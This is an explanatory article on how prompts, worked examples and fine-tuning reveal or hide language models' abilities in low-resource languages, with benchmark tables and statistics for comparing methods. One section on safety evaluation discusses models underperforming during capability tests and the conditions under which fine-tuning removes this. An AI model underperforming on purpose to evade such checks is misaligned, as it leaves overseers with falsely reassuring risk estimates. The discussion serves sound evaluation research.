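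The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under a standard prompt and its best score under any elicitation method tried. If the best-scoring method taught the model nothing, the standard prompt hid at least that much ability.

### Four ways to test the same grammar

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) reports the widest test of this kind, which covers grammar in 101 languages. The test uses the 121,305 sentence pairs of MultiBLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other has a single wrong ending. For example, one English pair differs only in whether many details "remain" or "remains" to be worked out. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, so the results may not hold for other kinds of grammar.

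Chen and Jumelet tested six families of open models in four ways. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences without a prompt. The second does the same after an English cue, such as "The following is a sentence in German." The third puts that cue in the language itself ("Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch."). The fourth asks the model which of two numbered sentences is correct and requires it to reply with 1 or 2. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family, where guessing would score 50%.

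| Method | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Probability after an English cue | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Probability after a native-language cue | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Asking outright | 70.1% | 69.6% |

The base models scored almost 12 points lower when asked which of two sentences was grammatically correct than when judged by the probability they gave each sentence. The probability scores had already shown that the models knew the grammar, so the question must have added some other difficulty. To answer it, a model has to understand what "grammatically correct" means, compare the two sentences and reply with the right digit.

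This difficulty varied greatly between models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.9% when scored by sentence probabilities to 54.5% when asked outright, while Gemma 4 31B fell only from 85.6% to 84.4%. Asking outright therefore made the gap between the two models' grammar scores look like 30 points, when it was less than 5 points by sentence probabilities. Asking may be the only option for closed models whose probabilities are not available.

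Sentence probability can mislead too. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model scored 72.2%, below the 4-billion-parameter version's 77.3%. Adding a native-language cue of one short sentence raised the larger model's score to 81.9% and the smaller one's to 80.4%, reversing their order.

### Why hidden knowledge is hard to see in low-resource languages

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text they have in Common Crawl. The highest tier has seven languages, including English, Russian and Spanish. The lowest has 36, including living languages such as Wolof and Bhojpuri and dead ones such as Gothic and Hittite. The table compares sentence probability with asking the model outright, for post-trained models in the highest and lowest tiers.

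| Model | Highest tier: probability | Highest tier: asked | Lowest tier: probability | Lowest tier: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 51.4% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 93.2% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 94.7% | 87.3% | 61.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2% | 91.3% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 97.0% | 96.7% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.8% | 98.4% | 61.1% | 65.3% |

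A model that can't handle a direct question will guess, and guessing scores about 50%. Asking Llama directly could therefore lower its score by up to 45 points in the highest tier, and the actual drop was 23. In the lowest tier, the score could fall by only about 13 points, and it fell by 12. Chen and Jumelet conclude that this kind of hidden knowledge is measurable only in high-resource languages, because the models show too little knowledge in other languages.

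The test sets are also small, with fewer than 20 sentence pairs for some of the lowest-tier languages. Even with 50 pairs, a score of 60% has a sampling error of about 7 points, which could easily hide a real difference between two methods in a single language.

The averages can still be compared by the share of its above-chance score that each model lost when asked outright. Llama lost about half in the highest tier (23 of 45 points) and nine tenths in the lowest (12 of 13). The other four models that did worse when asked also lost a larger share in the lowest tier. These figures are rough because some languages in the lowest tier had scores below 50%. They suggest that although the models knew little low-resource grammar, asking outright hid a larger share of it than of high-resource grammar.

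### Correcting for chance

The same correction changes what post-training seems to cost. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. If c is the chance level, then:

score = k + (1 − k) × c

k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

On a test with two choices per question, a score of 65% means that the model could answer about 30% of the questions and got half of the other 70% right by chance. A score of 98% means that it could answer 96%.

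| Amount of text | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36 | 65.31% | 62.53% | 2.78 | 18% |
| Middle | 20 | 83.21% | 79.00% | 4.21 | 13% |
| High | 38 | 93.86% | 89.94% | 3.92 | 9% |
| Highest | 7 | 97.85% | 94.51% | 3.34 | 7% |

Post-training lowered scores by the fewest points in the lowest tier. But the base models had scored only 15 points above chance in those languages, so a 2.8-point drop removed nearly a fifth of that margin. The highest tier lost more points, from a much larger margin.

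These shares come from the average scores. Chen and Jumelet instead calculate the share for each language and then average the results, leaving out languages where the base model scored 50% or less. For Gemma 3 27B, their method gives a loss of 20.6% in the lowest tier and 7.1% in the highest, compared with 30% and 7% when calculated from the averages. The lowest-tier figures differ partly because 12 languages in that tier score at or below chance, which pulls down the average and makes any loss larger relative to it.

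Under both methods, the lowest tier lost much more than the highest. The evidence that it also lost more than the middle tier is weaker, because Chen and Jumelet's 95% confidence interval for Gemma 3 in the lowest tier runs from 12.8% to 28.1%, which includes the middle tier's estimate of 16.1%.

The pattern also depends on the model. The two Gemma models account for three quarters of the points lost in the lowest tier. TinyAya, designed to cover many languages, had the opposite pattern, losing about 2% of its above-chance score in the lowest tier and 9% in the highest. None of the developers has published enough about post-training to explain these differences.

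Post-training may hide some of this knowledge rather than remove it. Chen and Jumelet gave base models the sentences as plain text, but gave them to post-trained models in chat format. For Gemma 4, post-training lowered accuracy on sentence probability from 85.6% to 76.1%. When asked outright, the post-trained version scored 82.3%, only 2 points below the base version, so it evidently still had much of the grammar it seemed to have lost.

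The pairs that a model got wrong after post-training were often ones where its base version had favored the grammatical sentence by a smaller margin. Gemma 4's base version typically rated the grammatical sentence about 150 times as likely as the other in pairs the post-trained version got wrong, compared with 3,000 times in pairs it still got right. This doesn't fully explain the difference between tiers, because among pairs with the same margin, the odds of a right answer becoming wrong after post-training were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest.

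### Does the language of the instruction matter?

Native-language cues made up a little of the shortfall in the lowest tier. Across 23 post-trained models, they added an average of 2.8 points in the 23 languages for which a full translation of the cue was available. These languages had averaged 68.4% without a cue, so the gain was about 15% of their above-chance score. In high-resource languages, the gain was close to zero.

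The other 13 languages in the tier had only a substitute cue, usually a shorter phrase naming the language. Scores in these languages rose 0.8 points on average, and the median gain was zero. But the models had averaged 48.6% in them without a cue, so they probably had almost no knowledge for any cue to bring out.

Cues may help more in low-resource languages because the models' preferences there are weaker. In the lowest tier, Gemma 3 27B's base version scored the two sentences within a factor of 2.7 of each other in 14% of pairs, compared with under 3% in the highest tier. When the scores are this close, a small change in the prompt can more easily change which sentence the model prefers.

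Including a cue mattered more than which language it was in. Averaged over all 101 languages, the English cue raised the largest post-trained models' accuracy by 1.8 points and the native cue raised it by 2.3, though Gemma 4 did better with the English cue. Most of the benefit could come from telling the model which language to expect, or from putting any text before the sentence. The study did not test a cue that named the wrong language, which would help separate these explanations.

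Evidence on longer instructions is mixed. Chen and Jumelet cite Etxaniz and colleagues, who found that multilingual models did better with prompts in English than in the language being tested. They also cite Poelman and de Lhoneux, who argue that English instructions conflate doing the task with understanding the language. A model that knows little Wolof might follow English instructions more easily, and so score higher, without understanding the Wolof text any better. The small advantage of native cues in MultiBLiMP does not settle this, because those cues contain no instructions.

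### Five prompts for one inference test

The instructions in *IrokoBench* are all in English, so its prompts differ only in wording. In the inference test, professional translators put 600 pairs of English sentences into each African language, apart from Swahili, which already had a version. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would score 33.3%. These are GPT-4o-mini's results:

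| Prompt | English | African languages | Gap in points | African score above chance, as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks if one sentence "entails or contradicts" the other, then lists three answers | 58.5% | 43.6% | 14.9 | 41% |
| 2. Asks "True, False, or Neither?" | 66.5% | 44.9% | 21.6 | 35% |
| 3. Describes the task and asks for one of three exact labels | 86.2% | 54.2% | 32.0 | 39% |
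| 4. Calls the model an expert in the named language | 58.5% | 51.5% | 7.0 | 72% |
| 5. Asks if the claim is "true", "false" or "inconclusive" | 77.3% | 50.9% | 26.4 | 40% |

Switching from the first prompt to the third raised the average score for African languages by 10.6 points and the English score by 27.7. The gap therefore more than doubled, from 14.9 to 32.0 points, even though both scores improved.

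The above-chance score in African languages was a similar percentage of the English one with the first and third prompts, at 41% and 39%. The third prompt roughly doubled the above-chance score in both English and the African languages, so the gap was small with the first prompt mostly because GPT-4o-mini performed poorly in English.

The fourth prompt is the exception, scoring no better than the first in English but 7.9 points better in African languages. Naming the language may have helped, as the cues did in MultiBLiMP, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini got its best African-language scores with the third prompt, whose published wording describes every sentence as English, though the researchers may have changed that word for each language.

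No prompt was best for every model. The third prompt also gave GPT-4o its best result in African languages, 64.3%, compared with 49.6% for the second. But Gemma 2 9B scored 34.5% in English with the third prompt, about the same as guessing, and 70.7% with the first. Llama 3.1 70B did best in French with the third prompt (65.2%), but its score in African languages was close to chance (34.3%). With the second prompt, it scored higher in African languages (38.0%) but only 50.7% in French. Choosing a prompt because it works well in a high-resource language can therefore hide what little a model can do in other languages.

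The best prompt can also differ between African languages. In Hausa, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% with the third prompt and 52.0% with the fourth. In Twi, it scored 47.5% with the third and 51.7% with the fourth, though a difference of that size could be chance with 600 questions.

Together with MultiBLiMP, these results also show that one kind of hidden knowledge may be a poor predictor of another. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B preferred the grammatical Amharic sentence in 98% of pairs, but its best score on Amharic inference with any of the five prompts was 39%. Matching a verb to its subject probably takes much less knowledge of Amharic than working out what two sentences imply, though it could instead be that all five prompts were poor. Even a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters got 95% of the Amharic pairs right, so the pairs may be easy to solve from familiar word endings.

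### When a score mostly reflects a broken prompt

Some of the largest prompt effects in Adelani and colleagues' *IrokoBench* results probably have little to do with language. On exam questions in English, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with one prompt and 39.4% with another. As published, the weaker prompt lists four answers but appears to leave out the question, although a footnote prints the same prompt with the question included. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.4% with this prompt, which it could hardly have done without seeing the question. The researchers ran closed models like GPT-4o-mini separately and extracted their answers differently, so an error in that process could explain the low score.

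In school-level maths, a bad prompt made the gap between languages disappear. With one prompt, Gemma 2 9B solved 68.8% of the problems in English and 18.7% in African languages. With another, it solved 7.6% in English and 11.2% in African languages, and did much better in Swahili (44.0%) than in English. Gemma's other English scores are much higher, so this result doesn't mean it is better at maths in Swahili. When a model does badly in Ewe, there is no such high score to suggest that the prompt is at fault.

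In *AfroBench*, Ojo and colleagues compared each model's score with its best prompt to its average score over all the prompts they tried, across 18 tasks. The difference was always under 6 points for translation, summaries and other tasks where the model writes text, but it was larger for some other tasks. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to wording in hate speech detection, maths, and answering questions across languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least sensitive model overall, and Gemma 2 9B was the most sensitive. Gemma 2 27B was less sensitive than the 9B version.

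Ojo's team report each model's score on its best prompt so that unlucky wording does not put any model at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable way to look for hidden ability, but it slightly overstates that ability. If five prompts were equally good and each score had an independent sampling error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points above the average. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the prompts use the same questions and therefore share some of their sampling error.

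### Fluent questions and filled-in templates

Sometimes the instruction is fine but the question itself is badly written. Many multilingual tests of factual knowledge translate a template such as "[X] was born in [Y]" separately from the names, then insert the names. The result is often ungrammatical. For example, the Russian template uses a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

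Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared these templates with whole sentences translated by Google Translate. They measured how often Llama 2 7B gave the right ending a higher probability than up to 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Filled-in template | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |
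| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

In Indonesian, the way the questions were written lowered the score by almost 24 points, making the model seem less knowledgeable than it was. Spanish and Croatian showed no such effect. The researchers had expected languages with less training data to gain more, but they found no clear trend. Croatian and Danish both made up tiny shares of Llama 2's training text, but of the two, only Danish improved.

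A mistranslated word can also create a false pattern in a model's results. The Czech template used the word for money in place of "capital". With that word, Llama 2 named the right capital for 52% of countries but the right country for 79% of capitals, which made its knowledge look much weaker in one direction. With the correct word, the scores were 89% and 83%.

Fluency alone may account for less of these gains than the table suggests. Google Translate sometimes added information, such as a note that "The Pianist" is a film, which could help the model find the answer. Semenov and Sennrich also had ChatGPT translate the sentences in the four Slavic languages while keeping the names supplied by the dataset. With those translations, scores rose only 3 to 4 points in Russian and Czech, barely rose in Ukrainian, and fell 5 points in Croatian.

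The study used one older model, and all nine languages have far more text than languages like Santali or Luganda, where automatic translation may be too poor to repair the questions. The original work on the dataset also found that correcting the templates by hand in German, Hindi and Japanese had little effect, though it tested an earlier kind of model.

### Worked examples can hide ability too

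Worked examples often make a prompt's requirements clearer, but they can make a good prompt worse. In *AfroBench*, five examples in the tested language raised Gemma 2 27B's score in African languages from 43% to 56% on inference, and from 35% to 57% on identifying what a user wants. They lowered its score on finding names from 51% to 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores fell from 62% to 36% on inference and from 53% to 24% on reading comprehension, both close to the scores expected from guessing.

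Gemini had already shown that it could read without the five examples, and adding them can't have removed that ability, so the few-shot prompt was the weak one in this case. A study that used only few-shot prompts would have missed almost everything Gemini could do on those two tests.

Examples help more clearly when a task takes several steps. Ojo and colleagues describe a Yoruba maths problem in which Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five do not grow. Without examples, GPT-4o gave a short answer of 30. With eight worked solutions in Yoruba, it wrote out the multiplication, subtracted five and reached 25. GPT-4o could already do this arithmetic in English, so the examples probably got it to apply a skill it had. Its average maths score in African languages rose from 50% to 55%.

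Other gains are harder to interpret. In one task, the model must restore the accents and tone marks removed from a sentence. Five examples improved GPT-4o's score by 16 points in Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon with very little text online. The examples may have helped the model use spellings it had learned in training, or they may have provided new information about which marks Ghomálá' uses.

The language of the examples can also matter, but it made only a small difference to GPT-3.5 in Razumovskaia and colleagues' Amharic intent test. Examples in Amharic or English probably could not have supplied most of what the model lacked there.

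### Are larger and newer models less sensitive?

Direct prompts hide less of a larger model's ability, at least in high-resource languages. In the highest-resource tier of MultiBLiMP, the smallest Gemma 3 base model scored 47 points lower when prompted directly than when scored by the probabilities it assigned to sentences. For the largest model, the gap was 7 points. In the lowest-resource tier, the gap was about 12 points for both models, so it did not shrink with size.

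Newer model families have also improved. Qwen 3.5 35B did almost as well when asked as it did on sentence probability, and the post-trained Gemma 4 did better when asked than on plain sentence probability in every tier.

Chen and Jumelet turned off thinking in the reasoning models to keep the comparison fair, so these results do not show how well those models would do if they could think before answering. Turning it off may have hurt some models. When asked outright, the base version of Qwen 3 8B got 70.2%, but the post-trained version got 50.7%, no better than guessing. The post-trained version still scored 78.2% on sentence probability, so it had not lost its grammatical ability. It may have depended on working through a question before choosing an answer, and running the same test with thinking turned on would help to show whether it did.

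## How should scores be compared and reported across languages?

The right test depends on what researchers want to know. To find out what Amharic speakers will get from a model, they should prompt it as those speakers would. To find out what someone could get the model to do, they should also look for better prompts and fine-tune it.

A model might pick the right topic for 41% of Amharic sentences with an ordinary prompt and 80% after fine-tuning on 701 labelled sentences. A news site that plans to use the model without fine-tuning should expect about 41%, and seeing only the 80% would set its expectations too high. But the 41% would mislead a linguist who wanted to know how much Amharic the model had learned before fine-tuning, because a poor prompt may have hidden some of that knowledge.

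Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its own testing. Its *System Card* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, though Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what the public will experience.

### When a low score is falsely reassuring

Underestimating a model is most serious when the ability is dangerous. A benchmark score shows that a model can do at least that well, whereas a safety assessment needs a figure that the model won't exceed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces such an upper limit. The testers choose a measure of harm, build a test that resembles the dangerous task, get the model to do as well as it can, and estimate how much harm it could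 do in real use. If they use a weak prompt, the estimate will be too low however carefully they do the rest.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could write convincing fake election news in Hausa. Its testers give the model a one-line instruction in English, and Hausa speakers find 10% of the resulting articles convincing. The developer decides that Hausa needs no special safeguards. A propagandist then puts twenty real Hausa news stories in the prompt, and 60% of the articles are convincing. The developer's test measured only what a careless user would get from the same model.

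Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge need to be interpreted differently, because an attacker can ask in English and translate the answer. A low score on a Hausa chemistry test would therefore be weak evidence of safety, even if the testers had elicited everything the model could do in Hausa.

When the concern is people misusing a model, Redwood Research suggests asking whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they represent. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more capable than the few lone terrorists who might try the same thing. By that reasoning, a team with no fluent Hausa speaker poorly represents Hausa-speaking propagandists, even if it is very good at prompting in English.

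Fine-tuning can give a safer estimate, but the essay argues that it does so only if the model underperforms on the training examples as well as on the test, training penalises the underperformance, and the penalty removes it. A developer who fine-tunes in English and tests in Hausa may not meet the first condition, because whatever holds the model back in Hausa might not affect its performance on the English examples. Fine-tuning on Hausa examples that closely resemble the test would fix this, but might teach the model the skill instead of revealing it. For a safety assessment, overestimating the model's ability in this way is usually better than underestimating it.

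### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning uses the same model for both, because otherwise differences between models could be mistaken for differences between methods. Both methods should also get the same labelled examples. If the prompt contains 30 sentences from SIB-200, the researchers should fine-tune on those 30, not on all 701 training sentences. SIB-200 has the same sentences in every language, so the 30 Amharic examples can also be translations of the 30 English ones.

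The number of examples that can be compared is limited by how many fit in a prompt. At about 30 tokens a sentence, the 701 training sentences take up roughly 21,000 tokens in English. Llama 3.2 needs about 12 times as many for Santali, or about 250,000, which is more than it can accept. When the full set doesn't fit, researchers should compare prompting and fine-tuning on the largest number of examples that does, and report fine-tuning runs with more examples separately.

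Every language, including English, should get equal effort, with the same number of prompts and the same number of learning rates tried in each, and equally fluent people writing the prompts. The settings themselves can differ, because a learning rate that suits English may be too high for Amharic. English is easy to neglect because its scores already look good. But if Amharic gains 25 points from fine-tuning and nobody has fine-tuned the model in English, researchers can't tell how much of the gain comes from learning the task.

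Researchers should choose prompts and settings on a *validation set*, such as the 99 sentences that SIB-200 sets aside in each language. They can then run the chosen version on the test questions once.

Researchers should also report scores at several training sizes, since the better method may change as examples are added. In Razumovskaia and colleagues' Marathi intent test, prompted Llama-3.1 was ahead of the fine-tuned models at 100 examples but behind at 500. Lu and colleagues tried ten prompt sizes between 0 and 1,000 examples and found that the last 750 retrieved examples added little. They would have missed this if they had tried only 5 and 1,000.

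Data splits should keep sentences from the same text together. Parshakov's 457 Komi-Yazva sentences come from 74 stories, and sentences in one story tend to share names, words and phrasing. A random split would put some of a story's sentences in the prompt and others in the test, making translation look easier than it would be for a new story. Parshakov instead divided the stories into five groups and tested each group using examples from the other four, so every sentence was tested once, without examples from its own story.

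The rule for choosing examples should also be the same in every language. Searching for whole words works badly in languages where a word can have many endings, because two forms of the same word may not match. Parshakov's search compares sequences of three to five characters, so it can find related forms. It always returns the same examples for a given test sentence, which lets other researchers repeat the experiment exactly.

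Finally, researchers should report how they scored failed answers. Anthropic's scores for two of its models on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools for jobs such as office work and web research, were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic traced the difference to runs that the leaderboard counted as failures because its software had produced no record of an attempt (8 of 324 runs for one model and 11 for the other). Many of the methods compared in low-resource languages differ by less than three points, and unusable answers are often much more common in those languages.

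### How much of a difference could be chance?

The test questions are a sample of all the questions the researchers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For a score of 50% on SIB-200's 204 test sentences, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 204), or 6.9 points, which gives a range of about 43% to 57%. The table gives the margin for other tests at the same score, using the test sizes that Ojo and colleagues list for *AfroBench*.

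| Test | Questions per language | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaRC, reading comprehension (smallest language) | 80 | ±11.0 |
| SIB-200, topics | 204 | ±6.9 |
| AfriMGSM, maths | 250 | ±6.2 |
| AfriMMLU, exam questions | 500 | ±4.4 |
| AfriXNLI, inference | 600 | ±4.0 |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 900 | ±3.3 |
| MMMLU, exam questions | 14,042 | ±0.8 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A margin of 3 points takes about 1,070 questions, more than most of these tests have in any one language.

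The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model is certain to get every similar question right. The Wilson interval works better in these cases, and gives a range of 84% to 100% for the same score. This matters for tests like MultiBLiMP, which has fewer than 20 sentence pairs in some languages.

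#### Comparing two methods on the same questions

Overlapping margins do not mean that two methods are equally good. When both methods answer the same questions, the ones they both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Only the questions on which they differ matter. If method A alone gets b questions right and method B alone gets c right, then:

difference = (b − c) / n

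standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

Suppose fine-tuning gets 122 of the 204 sentences right and prompting gets 106, a difference of 7.8 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of 9.6 points, so the difference could easily be zero. But if both methods got 92 of the same sentences right, there are 30 that only fine-tuning got right and 14 that only prompting got right. Comparing the methods sentence by sentence then gives a margin of 6.3 points, and fine-tuning is probably better by between 1.5 and 14 points.

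Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the model's answer to every question, which takes almost no effort. Publishing the answers also lets readers compare languages more precisely when the test uses the same sentences in each.

A comparison across many languages will still show some differences by chance. If two methods were equally good in all 20 languages of a study, about one language would show a "significant" difference at the 95% level.

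#### Related questions and repeated runs

All these margins hold only if the questions are independent. In the Komi-Yazva stories, a model that gets the main character's name right may do better on every sentence about her. If each story had six sentences and scores within a story had a correlation of 0.2, the 457 sentences would be about as informative as 230 independent ones. The actual loss is larger because the stories range from 1 to 75 sentences. Parshakov therefore calculates uncertainty by story instead of by sentence. One way to do this is to draw whole stories at random many times, recalculate the average each time, and see how much it varies.

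Fine-tuning adds another kind of chance. Training runs start from different random numbers, or *seeds*, which affect things like the order of the examples. With few examples, two runs on the same data can end up with quite different scores. The choice of examples for a few-shot prompt has a similar effect. If s is the standard error from the test questions, d is the standard deviation between runs, and the researchers average r runs, then:

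total standard error = √(s² + d² / r)

With 204 questions and a score near 50%, s is 3.5 points. If d is 5 points, a single run has a 95% margin of about 12 points, and an average of five runs has a margin of about 8. Averaging a thousand runs would still leave a margin of about 7, because every run would use the same 204 questions.

### Why the best of five prompts looks too good

Ojo and colleagues report the best result from five prompts for most tasks, and from three for tasks where the model writes longer text. If researchers choose the best prompt by its score on the test questions, that score is partly due to luck.

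Suppose all five prompts are equally good and would each score 50% on an endless supply of questions. On 204 questions, one might score 47% and another 54%. Reporting the 54% overstates what any of the prompts can do. On average, the overstatement from picking the best of five is:

bias = 1.16 × s × √(1 − ρ)

Here s is the standard error of each score and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different prompts. If the errors were uncorrelated, the bias on SIB-200 at a score of 50% would be 4.1 points. They are usually correlated, and with ρ = 0.5 the bias is 2.9 points.

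Picking the best prompt on the test set inflates scores more in some languages than in others. In English, where a model might score 90%, the standard error is only 2.1 points and the bias falls to 1.7 points, so the gap between English and Amharic would look about a point smaller than it is. Trying more prompts in one language than in the other can distort the gap even more. The best of 20 equally good prompts has about 1.6 times as much bias as the best of five, so a team that tries 20 prompts in Amharic and five in English will overstate its Amharic results relative to its English ones.

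Choosing the prompt on the validation set removes the bias, because a lucky score on those 99 sentences doesn't carry over to the test set. The choice will sometimes be wrong. If two prompts score 45% and 55% in the long run, 99 sentences are enough to identify the better one at least nine times in ten, but they are often too few to separate prompts that differ by only 2 points. Choosing the worse of two prompts that close lowers the score only slightly.

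The same goes for picking the best of several training runs. If runs differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five will beat the average by nearly 6 points. Comparing the best fine-tuning run with an average prompt therefore heavily favors fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues used one fixed template, which they list among the study's limitations. Their scores have no prompt-selection bias, but a different template might have brought out more ability. A study with the money to try several prompts can report both the average score, which shows how a typical prompt performs, and the test score of the prompt it chose on validation data.

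### What developers publish

Model developers give much less detail about languages than a fair comparison needs. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 includes results from two multilingual tests. Global MMLU consists of exam questions in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

| Model | Global MMLU, average of 42 languages | MILU, average of 11 languages |
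|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

These high scores make it unlikely that Fable 5.1 does badly in most of the 42 languages, but the report does not give a score for any single language. If 41 languages averaged 95%, the other could score 53% and the overall average would still be 94%. Likewise, the 0.4-point improvement over Fable 5 could mean that every language improved slightly or that one improved by 17 points and the rest stayed the same. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the report that Claude's output quality varies by language.

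The models used the highest thinking setting, which lets them reason at length before answering, with no tools and no special system prompt. The multilingual section doesn't state how many worked examples the prompts contained, if any, or whether the instructions were in English. It is therefore hard to tell whether the scores reflect what users typically get or the best the models can do. Many users probably get worse results because they use a lower thinking setting, while someone who searched for better prompts might improve on these scores.

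Anthropic ran Global MMLU once and MILU five times. Repeating a test shows how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not how much its score would change with different questions.

The tests also change between reports. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a third benchmark, INCLUDE, which takes its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. INCLUDE is a useful check on Global MMLU because a model could do well on translated questions and still know little about the places where people speak the language. The September report leaves out INCLUDE, so it offers no comparison with Opus 5 on local knowledge.

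For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI instead worked with outside researchers and people it calls language facilitators to build tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. It reported that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap between these languages and English. Five languages is a small number, but a Hausa speaker learns more from a Hausa score than from an average over 42 languages. Any report of a narrower gap should include the prompts, because changing their wording can widen or shrink the gap even if the model stays the same.

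#### Expectations for safety tests

Developers face stricter expectations when they test for dangerous abilities. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to minimising the risk of under-elicitation when they evaluate serious risks. The code includes fine-tuning and prompt engineering among the ways to do this, and testers are expected to match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The code does not call for the same effort on ordinary multilingual benchmarks, so a company could follow it fully and still publish only an average across languages.

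Anthropic already uses a stronger kind of elicitation in some of its safety tests. To measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research says that prompting such a model is convenient, because one version can serve for many tests, and is likely to remove general reluctance to do harmful tasks. It is less likely to remove underperformance limited to a few tasks, for which Redwood recommends fine-tuning on the tested ability. A model that can write propaganda in Hausa only after seeing a good example would have a different problem, which removing refusals would not fix.

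Outside evaluators often have too little time or access to check many languages. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of API access to test on five tasks how much the model might speed up AI research. A language test on the same schedule would have about two hours for each of 42 languages. An API also normally lets evaluators prompt a model but not fine-tune it. The UK's AI Security Institute found fine-tuning much more dependable than prompting at uncovering hidden abilities in its own test models, which is a good reason to give evaluators a way to fine-tune.

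### A results table for one language

The table below shows what a full set of results might look like. The figures are made up, for an imaginary model on the Amharic topic test, with English for comparison. Each score has a 95% margin of error that covers the choice of 204 test sentences and, where there were several runs, the variation between runs.

| Test | Amharic | English | What the figure shows |
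|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user's prompt | 41% ±7 | 78% ±6 | What people get from the model now |
| Unusable answers to that prompt | 18% | 1% | How often the answer named none of the seven topics |
| Best of five prompts, chosen on validation data | 50% ±7 | 84% ±5 | What clearer instructions bring out |
| 30 worked examples in the prompt | 63% ±7 | 88% ±5 | What a small labelled set adds without training |
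| The same 30 examples with their topics shuffled | 61% ±7 | 87% ±5 | Whether the gain depends on correct answers |
| Fine-tuned on the same 30 examples | 58% ±8 | 86% ±5 | What training adds with equally little data |
| 701 worked examples in the prompt | 74% ±6 | 91% ±4 | What prompting can do with all the data |
| Fine-tuned on the same 701 examples | 80% ±6 | 93% ±4 | The best result anyone has got from the model so far |

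Parshakov says the Komi-Yazva test can support some claims, such as that one model translates these stories better than another, but not others, such as that a model is ready for public use or good at languages in general. We can do the same for the imaginary model.

| Claim | Does the table support it? |
|---|---|
| People who write ordinary Amharic prompts get the right topic about 41% of the time. | Yes, for sentences like those in the test. |
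| The ordinary prompt hid some of the model's ability in Amharic. | Yes. Examples with shuffled topics raised the score by 20 points, and they could hardly have taught the model which sentences go with which topics. |
| The model can sort Amharic texts with about 80% accuracy. | Yes, for someone who has 701 labelled sentences and can fine-tune it. |
| The model already had the ability to score 80%. | No. Training on 701 sentences could have taught it part of that. |
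| The model can't do better than 80%. | No. Another method, or more data, might. |
| Fine-tuning works better than prompting in Amharic. | Not yet. Prompting is 5 points ahead with 30 examples and fine-tuning is 6 ahead with 701, and both differences need a question-by-question comparison. |
| The model can answer questions about an Amharic news story. | No. One or two familiar words can be enough to identify a topic. |

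The gap between Amharic and English depends noticeably on how unusable answers are scored. With the ordinary prompt, the gap is 37 points if unusable answers count as wrong. Leaving them out raises the Amharic score to 50% and the English score to 79%, which reduces the gap to 29 points. The 37-point gap is the one that matters to users. The 29-point gap roughly measures the difference in how well the model sorts the sentences it does answer.

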